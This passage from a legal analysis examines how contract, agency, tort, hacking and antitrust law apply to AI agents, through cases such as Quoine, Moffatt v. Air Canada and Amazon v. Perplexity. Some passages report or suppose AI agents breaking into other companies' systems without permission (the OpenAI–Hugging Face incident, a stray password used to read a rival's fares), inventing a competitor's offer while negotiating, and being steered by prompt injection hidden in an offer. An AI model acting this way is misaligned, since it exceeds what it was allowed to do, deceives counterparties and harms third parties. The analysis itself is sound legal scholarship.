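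The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers transactions in interstate or foreign commerce, including those in New York. Under 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h), courts may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie considers the Act's definition of an electronic agent broad enough to cover modern AI agents, but notes that courts still have to decide when attribution is appropriate.

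UETA's section on errors protects individuals more than the companies whose machines they deal with. Suppose a traveler books through a company's AI agent and types 10 rooms instead of 1. The traveler can undo the booking if the AI agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, such as a confirmation screen. The traveler must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. The company's terms of service cannot remove this right.

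Under the comment, an error made by the AI agent is a system error. The company has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake unless the other side skipped an agreed checking procedure that would have caught the error.

### Authority and secret spending limits

When a legal agent goes beyond the principal's instructions, agency law distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to use the same categories for AI agents. Actual authority covers what the principal has allowed the legal agent to do, either expressly or by implication. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the legal agent has permission. For example, a company that gives an employee the title of purchasing manager leads suppliers to expect that the employee has the usual powers of that job. A private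 instruction to spend no more than $50,000 limits the manager's actual authority but not their apparent authority.

A spending limit on an AI agent gives the company little protection against a supplier who does not know about it. The supplier must still reasonably believe that the agent has authority to make the contract. A company email address, the ability to sign electronically and a history of contracts that the company honored would all help show that this belief was reasonable. An order ten times larger than any before it would give a careful supplier reason to check with the company.

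The Restatement does not recognize software as a legal agent, so apparent authority applies to AI agents only by analogy. But a court could hold the company to the contract without that analogy. Contract law generally judges agreement by what a reasonable person would understand from a party's words and conduct, regardless of what the party privately intended. If an AI agent is a tool, its signature is the company's own conduct, and a limit the supplier never saw would not release the company because it is only a private intention.

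The two approaches can lead to different results if an AI agent gives a supplier a false figure for the limit of its authority. A human agent cannot create apparent authority simply by claiming to have it, because the supplier's belief must come from something the principal did. But if the AI agent is only a tool, the company has arguably made the false statement itself. Treating software as an instrument helps the deployer in tort, but here it could leave the deployer more exposed to liability.

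A company can also become bound later, through ratification. If it knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorized contract, the law may treat the contract as authorized from the start.

### When programs trade by mistake

A company that cannot deny the contract may try to cancel it for mistake. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied that doctrine to two trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that placed orders without human intervention. Quoine also traded on its own exchange, using a program that took prices from other exchanges and accounted for about 98% of the market-making trades. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which then lost access to outside prices.

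B2C2's software needed a price even when the market was empty, so Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. On April 19, the software sold about 309 ether to two other users for about 3,092 bitcoin, in 13 trades at roughly 250 times the market rate. The buyers had been trading with ether borrowed from Quoine, whose system was designed to close such positions automatically at the best available price. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

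The court found nothing in Quoine's contractual documents that allowed it to cancel the trades. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that mentioned canceling trades at an "aberrant value", but the court did not accept that this statement gave it the right to cancel.

Quoine also relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release one party from a contract if the other knew of its error. The judges therefore had to decide whose knowledge counted when two programs made the contract. The majority of four judges (Fountain Court, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020) looked to the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency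 related trial* explains that such a program generally does only what its programmer told it to do.

Under the majority's test, Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and that he acted to take advantage of the mistake. The trial judge had considered Boonen's state of mind only as of the time he wrote the software. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the appeal judges extended the period to when the contract was made. A programmer who notices an error while the program is running therefore cannot safely ignore it.

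Boonen had no actual knowledge of a mistake. Asia Law Network adds that the court saw the buyers' mistake as one about how the platform worked, which the doctrine does not cover. B2C2 won its contract claim but lost its separate claim for breach of trust. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, gave more weight to what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices.

The majority's test works badly for AI agents. An AI agent may respond differently to the same input, and it may offer a price that no programmer chose. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines such software under Singapore's law of mistake. When a deployer rents its model, the people who trained the model work for another company and have probably never heard of the contract. A court could consider what the deployer's own employees knew, but that would reward a deployer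 for not watching its AI agent. Mance's approach avoids this problem because a court can judge how a price would look to a reasonable trader without finding a human who knew about it.

US law gives the mistaken party somewhat more protection. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which UETA's drafters cite, a company may cancel a contract if it made a serious mistake about a basic assumption of the contract, the other side had reason to know of the mistake, and the company did not bear the risk of it. A supplier who receives an order for $700,000 instead of the usual $7,000 has reason to know of the mistake. For less obvious errors, a court may decide that the company took the risk when it let an AI agent sign contracts without review.

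### Counterparties who trick the AI agent

The company has a much better case if the counterparty caused the error deliberately. For example, a hotel might hide white text in its offer that instructs any AI system reading it to accept the highest price, a technique called prompt injection. The company could argue that the hotel obtained the contract by fraud, which normally allows the victim to cancel. The court in Bockhorst also considered honesty, distinguishing his case from earlier ones in which policyholders had concealed a loss from the insurer.

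Hard bargaining is not fraud. A customer who asks an AI agent for a discount twenty times until it gives in has deceived nobody, and the company is in the same position as if a tired clerk had agreed. But if a customer finds a phrase that makes an airline's AI agent offer any flight for $1, the customer cannot reasonably believe that the airline meant to agree, because the price alone indicates an error.

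### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may also have to pay for a false statement that never became part of a contract. The Civil Resolution Tribunal considered such a statement in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the correct policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

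Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for all the information there. Customers, he found, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

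The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless, as well as that its statement was false and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he did not explain what care would have been enough. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defeat such a claim, but the same testing would not excuse a breach of contract.

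The *Moffatt* decision carries little weight as precedent. The tribunal is an online body for claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and there was no oral hearing. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. No US court has to follow it, but a judge could easily adopt its reasoning, which does not depend on any theory of what an AI agent is.

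### Google's AI summaries in Munich

A Munich court reached a similar conclusion about Google on May 28, 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. One summary began by confirming that a publisher was "known for dubious business practices". The first source both summaries cited did not mention the publishers, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

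German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich court instead held Google directly liable because the summaries were its own content. They had their own wording and structure, and they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the source websites over claims those websites had never made.

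Google replied that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this argument because readers may take a self-contained answer at face value and the summaries contained no warning that they might be unreliable.

The publishers obtained an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, although two of their claims failed. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that the ruling was not final and that Google said it would appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may consider the broader question in another case, since a court in Hamm allowed an appeal from its own ruling on AI statements that May. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI summary could be unlawful, but it dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

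The Munich case concerned reputation, so it does not establish that an AI agent's promise is a contract. A US court would also have to consider Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for information that others provide. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that Google's summaries rewrite other people's words, as a newspaper article does. Schneier would hold companies to what their AI agents say and sign as if human employees had said or signed it, for much the same reason Diamantis gives.

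### What a disclaimer can do

General warnings have not helped companies much in these cases. Quoine's risk statement did not let it cancel the trades. Air Canada relied on its standard terms (the tariff) but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so the tribunal did not decide whether a clear term would have protected the airline. The Munich judges observed that AI summaries would be far less useful if people had to check every link. Frankfurt Kurnit says a deployer and its AI vendor can divide the costs by contract, but their agreement does not bind consumers or regulators.

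A specific notice is more useful than a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes", which leaves a supplier unsure which promises to doubt. The specific notice changes what the other side can reasonably believe. For example, a supplier who reads "contracts above $50,000 require our purchasing director's signature" knows when to ask for that signature.

### The refund and the hotel contract

In act (a), the travel seller's AI agent promised a customer a refund that company policy forbids. If the promise came before the purchase and persuaded the customer to buy, the seller will probably have to honor it. The seller had put the AI agent in charge of refunds, so the customer could reasonably believe the agent had authority to promise one. The customer could also claim negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, but would have to prove the seller was careless.

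A promise made after the purchase is harder to enforce. US courts generally require consideration, meaning each side gives something in exchange, and a customer who has already paid may have given nothing new for the promise. The promise may still bind the seller if the customer reasonably relied on it, for example by canceling a trip. In either case, the seller's best defense is that the customer had seen the real policy, perhaps because the booking page said "nonrefundable" beside the price. Moffatt suggests a link to the policy would not be enough. Repeated false promises could also draw the attention of a consumer-protection agency, even if each customer lost little.

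In act (b), the AI agent signed a $70,000 contract with a hotel although its limit was $50,000, so it lacked actual authority. But if the seller let the AI agent negotiate and sign in its name, and the hotel did not know about the limit, the contract probably binds the seller for the full $70,000. Under UETA and E-SIGN, the lack of human review is not in itself a defense. A defense of mistake is also unlikely to succeed unless the price was so strange that the hotel should have noticed. If the seller refuses to perform, it will owe the hotel damages for its loss, which could be well below $70,000 if the hotel can resell the rooms.

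If the hotel knew about the limit, it could not reasonably believe that the AI agent had authority, and the seller could reject the contract. The seller should do so promptly, because it may ratify the contract if its managers learn of it and keep selling the rooms. If the hotel also used an AI agent, the court would have to decide whose belief mattered. Asking what the programmer knew, as in Quoine, would probably help little, so the court might instead ask what a reasonable hotel would have understood from the messages.

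The seller might be able to recover its loss from a human employee who had ignored the limit. If an AI agent made the error, the seller would have to seek recovery under its contract with the developer, and that contract may well disclaim liability for such errors.

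## Wrongs that require knowledge or intent

A hotel can enforce a contract against a company without proving what anyone at the company knew. Fraud, hacking and most serious crimes are harder to establish because the claimant or prosecutor must also prove a state of mind. For example, a car dealer who turns back an odometer before selling the car commits fraud. If an earlier owner turned it back and the dealer suspected nothing, the dealer has not committed fraud, even though the buyer is just as badly off.

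An AI agent can cause the same kind of loss as a deliberate wrong even when no human has the required knowledge or intent. While bargaining with a hotel, for example, it might invent a lower offer from a competitor and get the hotel to cut its price, though nobody told it to make a false statement or knew that it had. According to the online journal Just Security, criminal law has usually held a technology's operator responsible. But an AI model may do things that neither its creator nor its user expected. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) concludes that criminal law falls short when AI causes certain harms and no identifiable human committed a crime.

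The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962, ranks states of mind by how blameworthy they are. A person acts purposely when trying to bring about a result, knowingly when practically certain it will follow, recklessly when consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when failing to notice a risk a reasonable person would have noticed. Fraud generally requires at least recklessness about whether a statement is true, and hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge.

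### How a company acquires a state of mind

A corporation has no mind of its own, so courts treat its employees' knowledge and intent as the company's, a practice called imputation. The Supreme Court approved it for crimes in New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States (1909). An assistant traffic manager had given sugar shippers refunds that brought their rates below the published ones, in violation of a federal statute. The railroad objected that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that corporations conducted most of the country's business and that Congress could not control them effectively if they were immune from punishment.

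A company can be convicted of a crime that it had instructed its employee not to commit. In United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp. (1972), the employee in charge of purchasing at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. The hotel's managers had told the employee not to take part in any such boycott, but a federal appeals court upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction. If an AI agent had made the same threat against the same instructions, the prosecutor would have had no guilty employee whose intent could count as Hilton's.

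Courts have sometimes found that a company knew something no single employee knew. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a customer made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time by handing a teller several checks that were each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but this bank did not report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the other parts, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved this "collective knowledge" instruction, reasoning that companies divide work and knowledge into small parts and should not escape liability by doing so.

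Critics doubt that the case supports a general rule. The offense also required willfulness, and the court relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that the bank really lost because it avoided learning the truth. In United States v. Science Applications International Corp. (2010), another appeals court rejected a collective knowledge instruction in a civil fraud case. The court objected to combining pieces of innocent knowledge, held by employees who might never have spoken to one another, and treating the result as guilty knowledge.

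Courts are even less willing to combine several employees' states of mind to find intent. In Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France (1996), which concerned a shipment of carpets damaged by rain, the court held that several employees' carelessness did not amount to willful misconduct by the airline. This limits the use of collective knowledge in a case about an AI agent. One employee may know that the agent can read a certain folder, and another may know that the folder contains a rival's password. Between them they know that the agent could break into the rival's system, but neither intends it to.

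A company may also be liable if its employees deliberately avoided finding out what its AI agent had done. Under Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), willful blindness counts as knowledge if a person believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An employee who switched off the log after hearing that the agent had probably broken into a computer system might meet this test, but one who merely failed to read the log would not.

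### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. It covers nearly every computer connected to the internet. Several of its offenses matter for AI agents, and they require different states of mind:

- Section 1030(a)(2) covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information.
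- Section 1030(a)(4) covers accessing a computer without authorization, knowingly and with intent to defraud, and thereby obtaining something of value.
- Section 1030(a)(5)(A) covers knowingly transmitting code and thereby intentionally causing damage.
- Section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage.
- Section 1030(a)(5)(C) covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and causing damage and loss, whatever the person's state of mind about the damage.

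Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that section 1030(a)(5)(B) could apply to a developer. They say a company may be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, asks it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. OpenAI's test fits that description. But recklessness is enough only for the damage element of this offense. The prosecutor must still prove that someone intentionally accessed the victim's computer, and a developer that thought it had sealed off its AI agents did not intend them to enter anyone's computer.

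In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he expected, and machines around the country crashed. In United States v. Morris (1991), the appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute then in force required him to intend only the access, not the damage, and he had written the program to enter other people's computers. The case would help a prosecutor if a company sent an AI agent into someone else's system and the agent did more harm than planned, but it would be of little help if the company had not sent the agent there.

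Cohen and colleagues also cite Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia let a claim proceed over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car. Porsche had chosen to send the update, so this case has the same limitation.

A victim who sues under the CFAA faces the same problem as a prosecutor, because a civil claim requires a violation of the Act. The Act also rules out civil claims over the negligent design of software. A victim who can show only that a developer built its AI agent carelessly must therefore sue under another law.

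Justice Department policy makes a prosecution harder still by requiring prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these incidents under the current statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the order cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

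### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading decision on AI agents under the CFAA concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an AI agent, the Assistant, which a user can ask to find a product on Amazon and buy it through the user's own password-protected account. Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, but Perplexity released Comet anyway. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity also declined to have the Assistant identify itself with a "user-agent string", a short label that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

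Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's similar Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, about a service that logged in to Facebook with its users' passwords. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the case established that a platform can withdraw an outside company's permission even if users willingly shared their passwords with it, and that the company breaks the law if it keeps accessing the platform after a cease-and-desist letter.

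On March 9, 2026, a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, whether or not Amazon's customers had.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4. Judge Milan D. Smith Jr., writing for a panel of three, began by asking who had accessed Amazon's computers, a question the district court had passed over quickly. The Supreme Court had explained in Van Buren v. United States (2021) that access means entering a computer system or a part of one, so Judge Smith looked at how the Assistant worked. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions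 for the next step. The user's browser then communicates with Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly, the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

The court also considered whether the Assistant itself could have accessed Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Judge Smith read that word to mean a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the conclusion: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". The statutory definition the court cited includes corporations as well as individuals, so the company that runs an AI agent can count as "whoever" even though the agent cannot.

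The earlier cases did not change the result. In Power Ventures, the defendant's own systems caused messages to appear on Facebook, and the court focused on authorization and did not analyze access much. In Meta v. BrandTotal (2022), a district court considered a browser extension that only collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. The Assistant did more than that, but Perplexity's servers still did not communicate with Amazon's.

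Judge Smith also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The court worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). The California claim was likely to fail for a similar reason. Although that statute defines access more broadly, the court still asked which person had accessed the computer or caused the access. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak, since it rested partly on the possibility that the Assistant would not pick the best product or price.

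The court's reasoning is weakest where it emphasizes whose computer sent the messages. Perplexity's servers determined the individual steps, while the user may have typed one sentence and stopped watching. If a company moved the same software from the user's laptop to its own servers, the legal result might change even though the customer would notice no difference. But the court had good reason to be concerned about shoppers. They had Amazon accounts and were buying things for themselves, and few of them would have expected to face a hacking charge.

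The ruling concerned only Amazon's chances of success at an early stage, and the case has returned to the district court. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 in losses that its claim requires. According to HaystackID, a legal technology company, the panel also did not rule on a CFAA fraud provision that Amazon had not pressed on appeal. The court left open whether an AI agent with more autonomy, or a developer with more control over it, would change the result. It also expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. It said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

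The decision is less comforting for deployers than for developers like Perplexity. It favored Perplexity because the court attributed the access to the user, and a business that runs an AI agent for its own purposes is in the user's position. Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's article on his blog with his own comments, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead. A shopper with a valid Amazon account would have a good defense to a hacking claim, but a business whose AI agent had used somebody else's password would not.

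### When no user gave the order

Nobody asked OpenAI's AI agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, so a court could not attribute that access to a user, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. OpenAI was running the agents itself. If they were tools, OpenAI was the obvious one using them, and a court could reasonably find that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face's servers. The court would then have to decide whether OpenAI had done so intentionally. *Amazon v. Perplexity* does not help answer that question, because the shoppers in that case plainly meant to visit Amazon.

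Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident. The result, he said, would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt", as Johnson reports. The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds what a prosecutor would lack, an employee's state of mind that the law can impute to OpenAI.

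Ohm testified that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws, and he pointed to tort law and consumer protection law as alternatives (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He also asked Congress to consider strict liability where an AI agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). A statute limited to those harms might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody and may not have affected critical infrastructure.

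Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company "would have to be at least reckless", which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway. The Model Penal Code sets a lower bar for recklessness. Under the Code, near certainty amounts to knowledge, and a person can be reckless about a risk that will probably never materialize. By that definition, a developer could well be reckless if it knew its AI agents had recently escaped from a similar test and ran the test again without fixing the problem.

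Calo adds that it should now be easier to prove that a company could have anticipated such an attack, because attacks have begun to happen. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly say it did not know what its AI agents could do, and that later incidents are "at a minimum knowing". That goes too far. A car manufacturer knows that some of its cars will be in fatal crashes, but it does not knowingly kill the victims. Earlier incidents give a company knowledge of a risk, which supports a finding of recklessness, but they do not show that it knew about the break-in its AI agent was carrying out.

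Hugging Face's chief executive said soon after the attack that the company would not take legal action for the time being, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29, 2026. It seeks an injunction against unauthorized access to other people's systems, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's statute covers causing a computer to be accessed, which describes OpenAI's role better than the CFAA's wording does. But the statute also requires the defendant to act knowingly, so the group still has to prove a state of mind.

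Congress could remove some of the uncertainty. Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced legislation to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A recklessness standard would let courts examine the human decision to release or deploy an AI agent instead of looking for someone who intended the break-in.

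### Intent without a guilty human

Several scholars have proposed ways to fill this gap that don't require finding a human who knew. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that AI systems have no intentions and propose judging them by objective standards. A court could ask whether the software's conduct was reasonable, or treat the company as intending the foreseeable consequences of using it. Ayres and Balkin argue that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. Under this approach, a court considering the invented hotel offer would ask what an honest negotiator in the AI agent's position would have known about the statement.

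Replacing intent with foreseeability works well for civil wrongs that judges developed, because judges can adjust them. It is much harder to do for a crime. The CFAA's text says "intentionally", and a court that replaced that word with "foreseeably" would convict people for carelessness that Congress had not made a crime. The rule of lenity also weighs against the change.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay instead offer a functional account of intent, under which a court would look at how a goal shapes behavior and would not have to decide whether the software has an inner life. Suppose an AI agent tries to open a rival's database, meets a locked login page, searches the company's files for a password and tries again. Its conduct is organized around getting in. The evidence of intent would be stronger if the first password had failed and the agent had looked for another.

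Logs can provide this evidence, and in the OpenAI case some of the models' reasoning text even mentioned the lack of permission. But the text a model produces before acting may not accurately reflect what caused the action. A functional account may show that the AI agent intended to break in, but a court would still need a reason to attribute that intent to the company, and the Ninth Circuit recently described such software as a tool.

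Mihailis Diamantis argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that a company's algorithms can be part of the corporate mind when the company relies on them to do its thinking. He builds on a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything down in a notebook. Otto consults the notebook as other people consult their memory, so Clark and Chalmers regard it as part of his mind. On Diamantis's view, if an AI agent negotiates a company's contracts, the company knows what the agent knows about those contracts.

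Imputing an AI agent's information to the company fits the courts' original reason for imputation, which was that companies act through others and should not profit from wrongs committed on their behalf. But it could also attribute far too much knowledge to a company. An AI agent may process every email the business receives, and the company would then "know" about a warning that no employee had read. The court in Science Applications objected to adding up the innocent knowledge of a few employees, and it would presumably object even more to adding up the contents of ten million documents. A narrower version would count only the information that the AI agent used in committing the wrong.

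*Operational Agency*, a more recent article, proposes using the software's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. A court would use how strongly the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of how much care its makers took. The court would then map how the developer, deployer and user each contributed to the harm. This approach requires the least change in the law, since judges already infer what people intended from the tools they chose. If a company built an AI agent to obtain competitors' data by any means and removed its restrictions, a jury could infer that the company wanted it to break into their systems. But if everyone involved behaved sensibly, the court will find no culprit, and a charge that requires intent should fail.

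Abbott and Sarch conclude that convicting the AI system itself is not an incoherent idea, but that more modest changes to criminal law and civil liability would probably work better.

### Price-fixing by algorithm

Price-fixing requires an agreement and a human or corporate defendant. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with competitors and using an algorithm to carry out the plan. He was guilty regardless of the algorithm, because humans had already made the agreement.

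Software may also keep prices high without any agreement between competitors. In computer simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, simple pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs too, then gradually returned to high prices. Customers would pay as much as under a cartel, but section 1 of the Sherman Act does not generally prohibit competitors from reacting to one another's prices. In Gibson v. Cendyn Group (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing program.

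AI agents that can send messages are a harder case. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), two programs can form a contract that no human has read. If one company's agent offers to keep room prices above $200 and another company's agent accepts, a court might therefore find an agreement. Neither company could then defend itself by arguing that no humans had discussed prices. A criminal prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

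### The rival's fares, before and after the company knows

In act (c), the travel seller's AI agent read a rival's fares with a stray password. If the rival sued under the CFAA, a court that followed *Amazon v. Perplexity* would probably attribute the access to the seller, because the AI agent was working on the seller's business and no customer had sent it to the rival's system. The rival could easily show that it had not authorized the login. It would also have to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which could include the cost of investigating the break-in. Bookings it lost because the seller knew its fares would not count, because the Act covers lost revenue only when service was interrupted.

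The claim would probably fail on intent if no employee knew about the login. The three earlier warnings might help the rival if one of them reported that the AI agent was using passwords nobody had given it. The compliance team's knowledge would then count as the seller's, even though the board had heard nothing, and the seller would have knowingly taken a risk. But recklessness matters under section 1030(a)(5)(B) only if the intruder caused damage, which means impairing data or a system, and reading fares impairs neither. The rival would still have to prove that the seller intended the access.

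The rival would have a better chance under the scholarly theories. Under Diamantis's theory, the AI agent's search for a way into the rival's system would count as the seller's own, at least if the seller relied on the AI agent to compare prices. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the seller should have foreseen the login. A judge could adopt either approach more easily in a tort case than under a criminal statute.

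Once a manager reads the log, understands what the AI agent is doing and lets it continue, the seller can no longer say that later logins were unexpected, and a court could find them intentional. The manager does not have to be senior, because a company can acquire knowledge through any employee whose job includes dealing with the matter. Approving the first login after it happened could make the seller liable in tort, but it would not normally make that login a crime, because criminal intent has to exist when the act takes place.

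The fares the AI agent has already copied create a separate risk. Under federal trade secret law, a company can be liable for using a secret if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Prices on the rival's public website are not secret, but discounts the rival has negotiated with corporate customers may be. The manager should therefore cut off the AI agent's access, keep the fares away from the pricing team and preserve the log. Deleting the log to obstruct a federal investigation would itself be a crime, and the person responsible would have the required intent.

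## The company's own carelessness in deploying and supervising an AI agent

A company may have been careless in setting up its AI agent even if it never meant the agent to break into anything. Negligence is the tort of failing to take reasonable care. It is a form of direct liability, so the victim must prove that the company was at fault, but not that the AI agent committed a wrong or intended anything. For example, a court can find a farmer negligent for leaving a gate open without considering the intent of the cow that wandered onto the road and caused a crash. Och (2026) observes in *Negligence & AI* that plaintiffs in AI cases increasingly rely on negligence because it is flexible and broadly available.

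The victim must prove that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that courts can apply these requirements to AI agents with modest adjustments.

### Who can claim

Lawfare describes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, which a company owes to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. The duty is much narrower for purely financial loss, because one mistake could otherwise lead to claims from a great many people. If a builder carelessly drops a beam that crushes a car and closes a street for a week, the builder pays for the car but usually not for the sales that nearby shops lost.

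This limit matters because AI agents doing office work mostly cause financial loss. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which then defrauds a customer. Existing negligence law generally gives the customer no claim, and a fraud claim fails if no human knew of the lie. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls this a "remedial black-hole" and proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The proposal concerns developers, but a court could apply the same reasoning to deployers.

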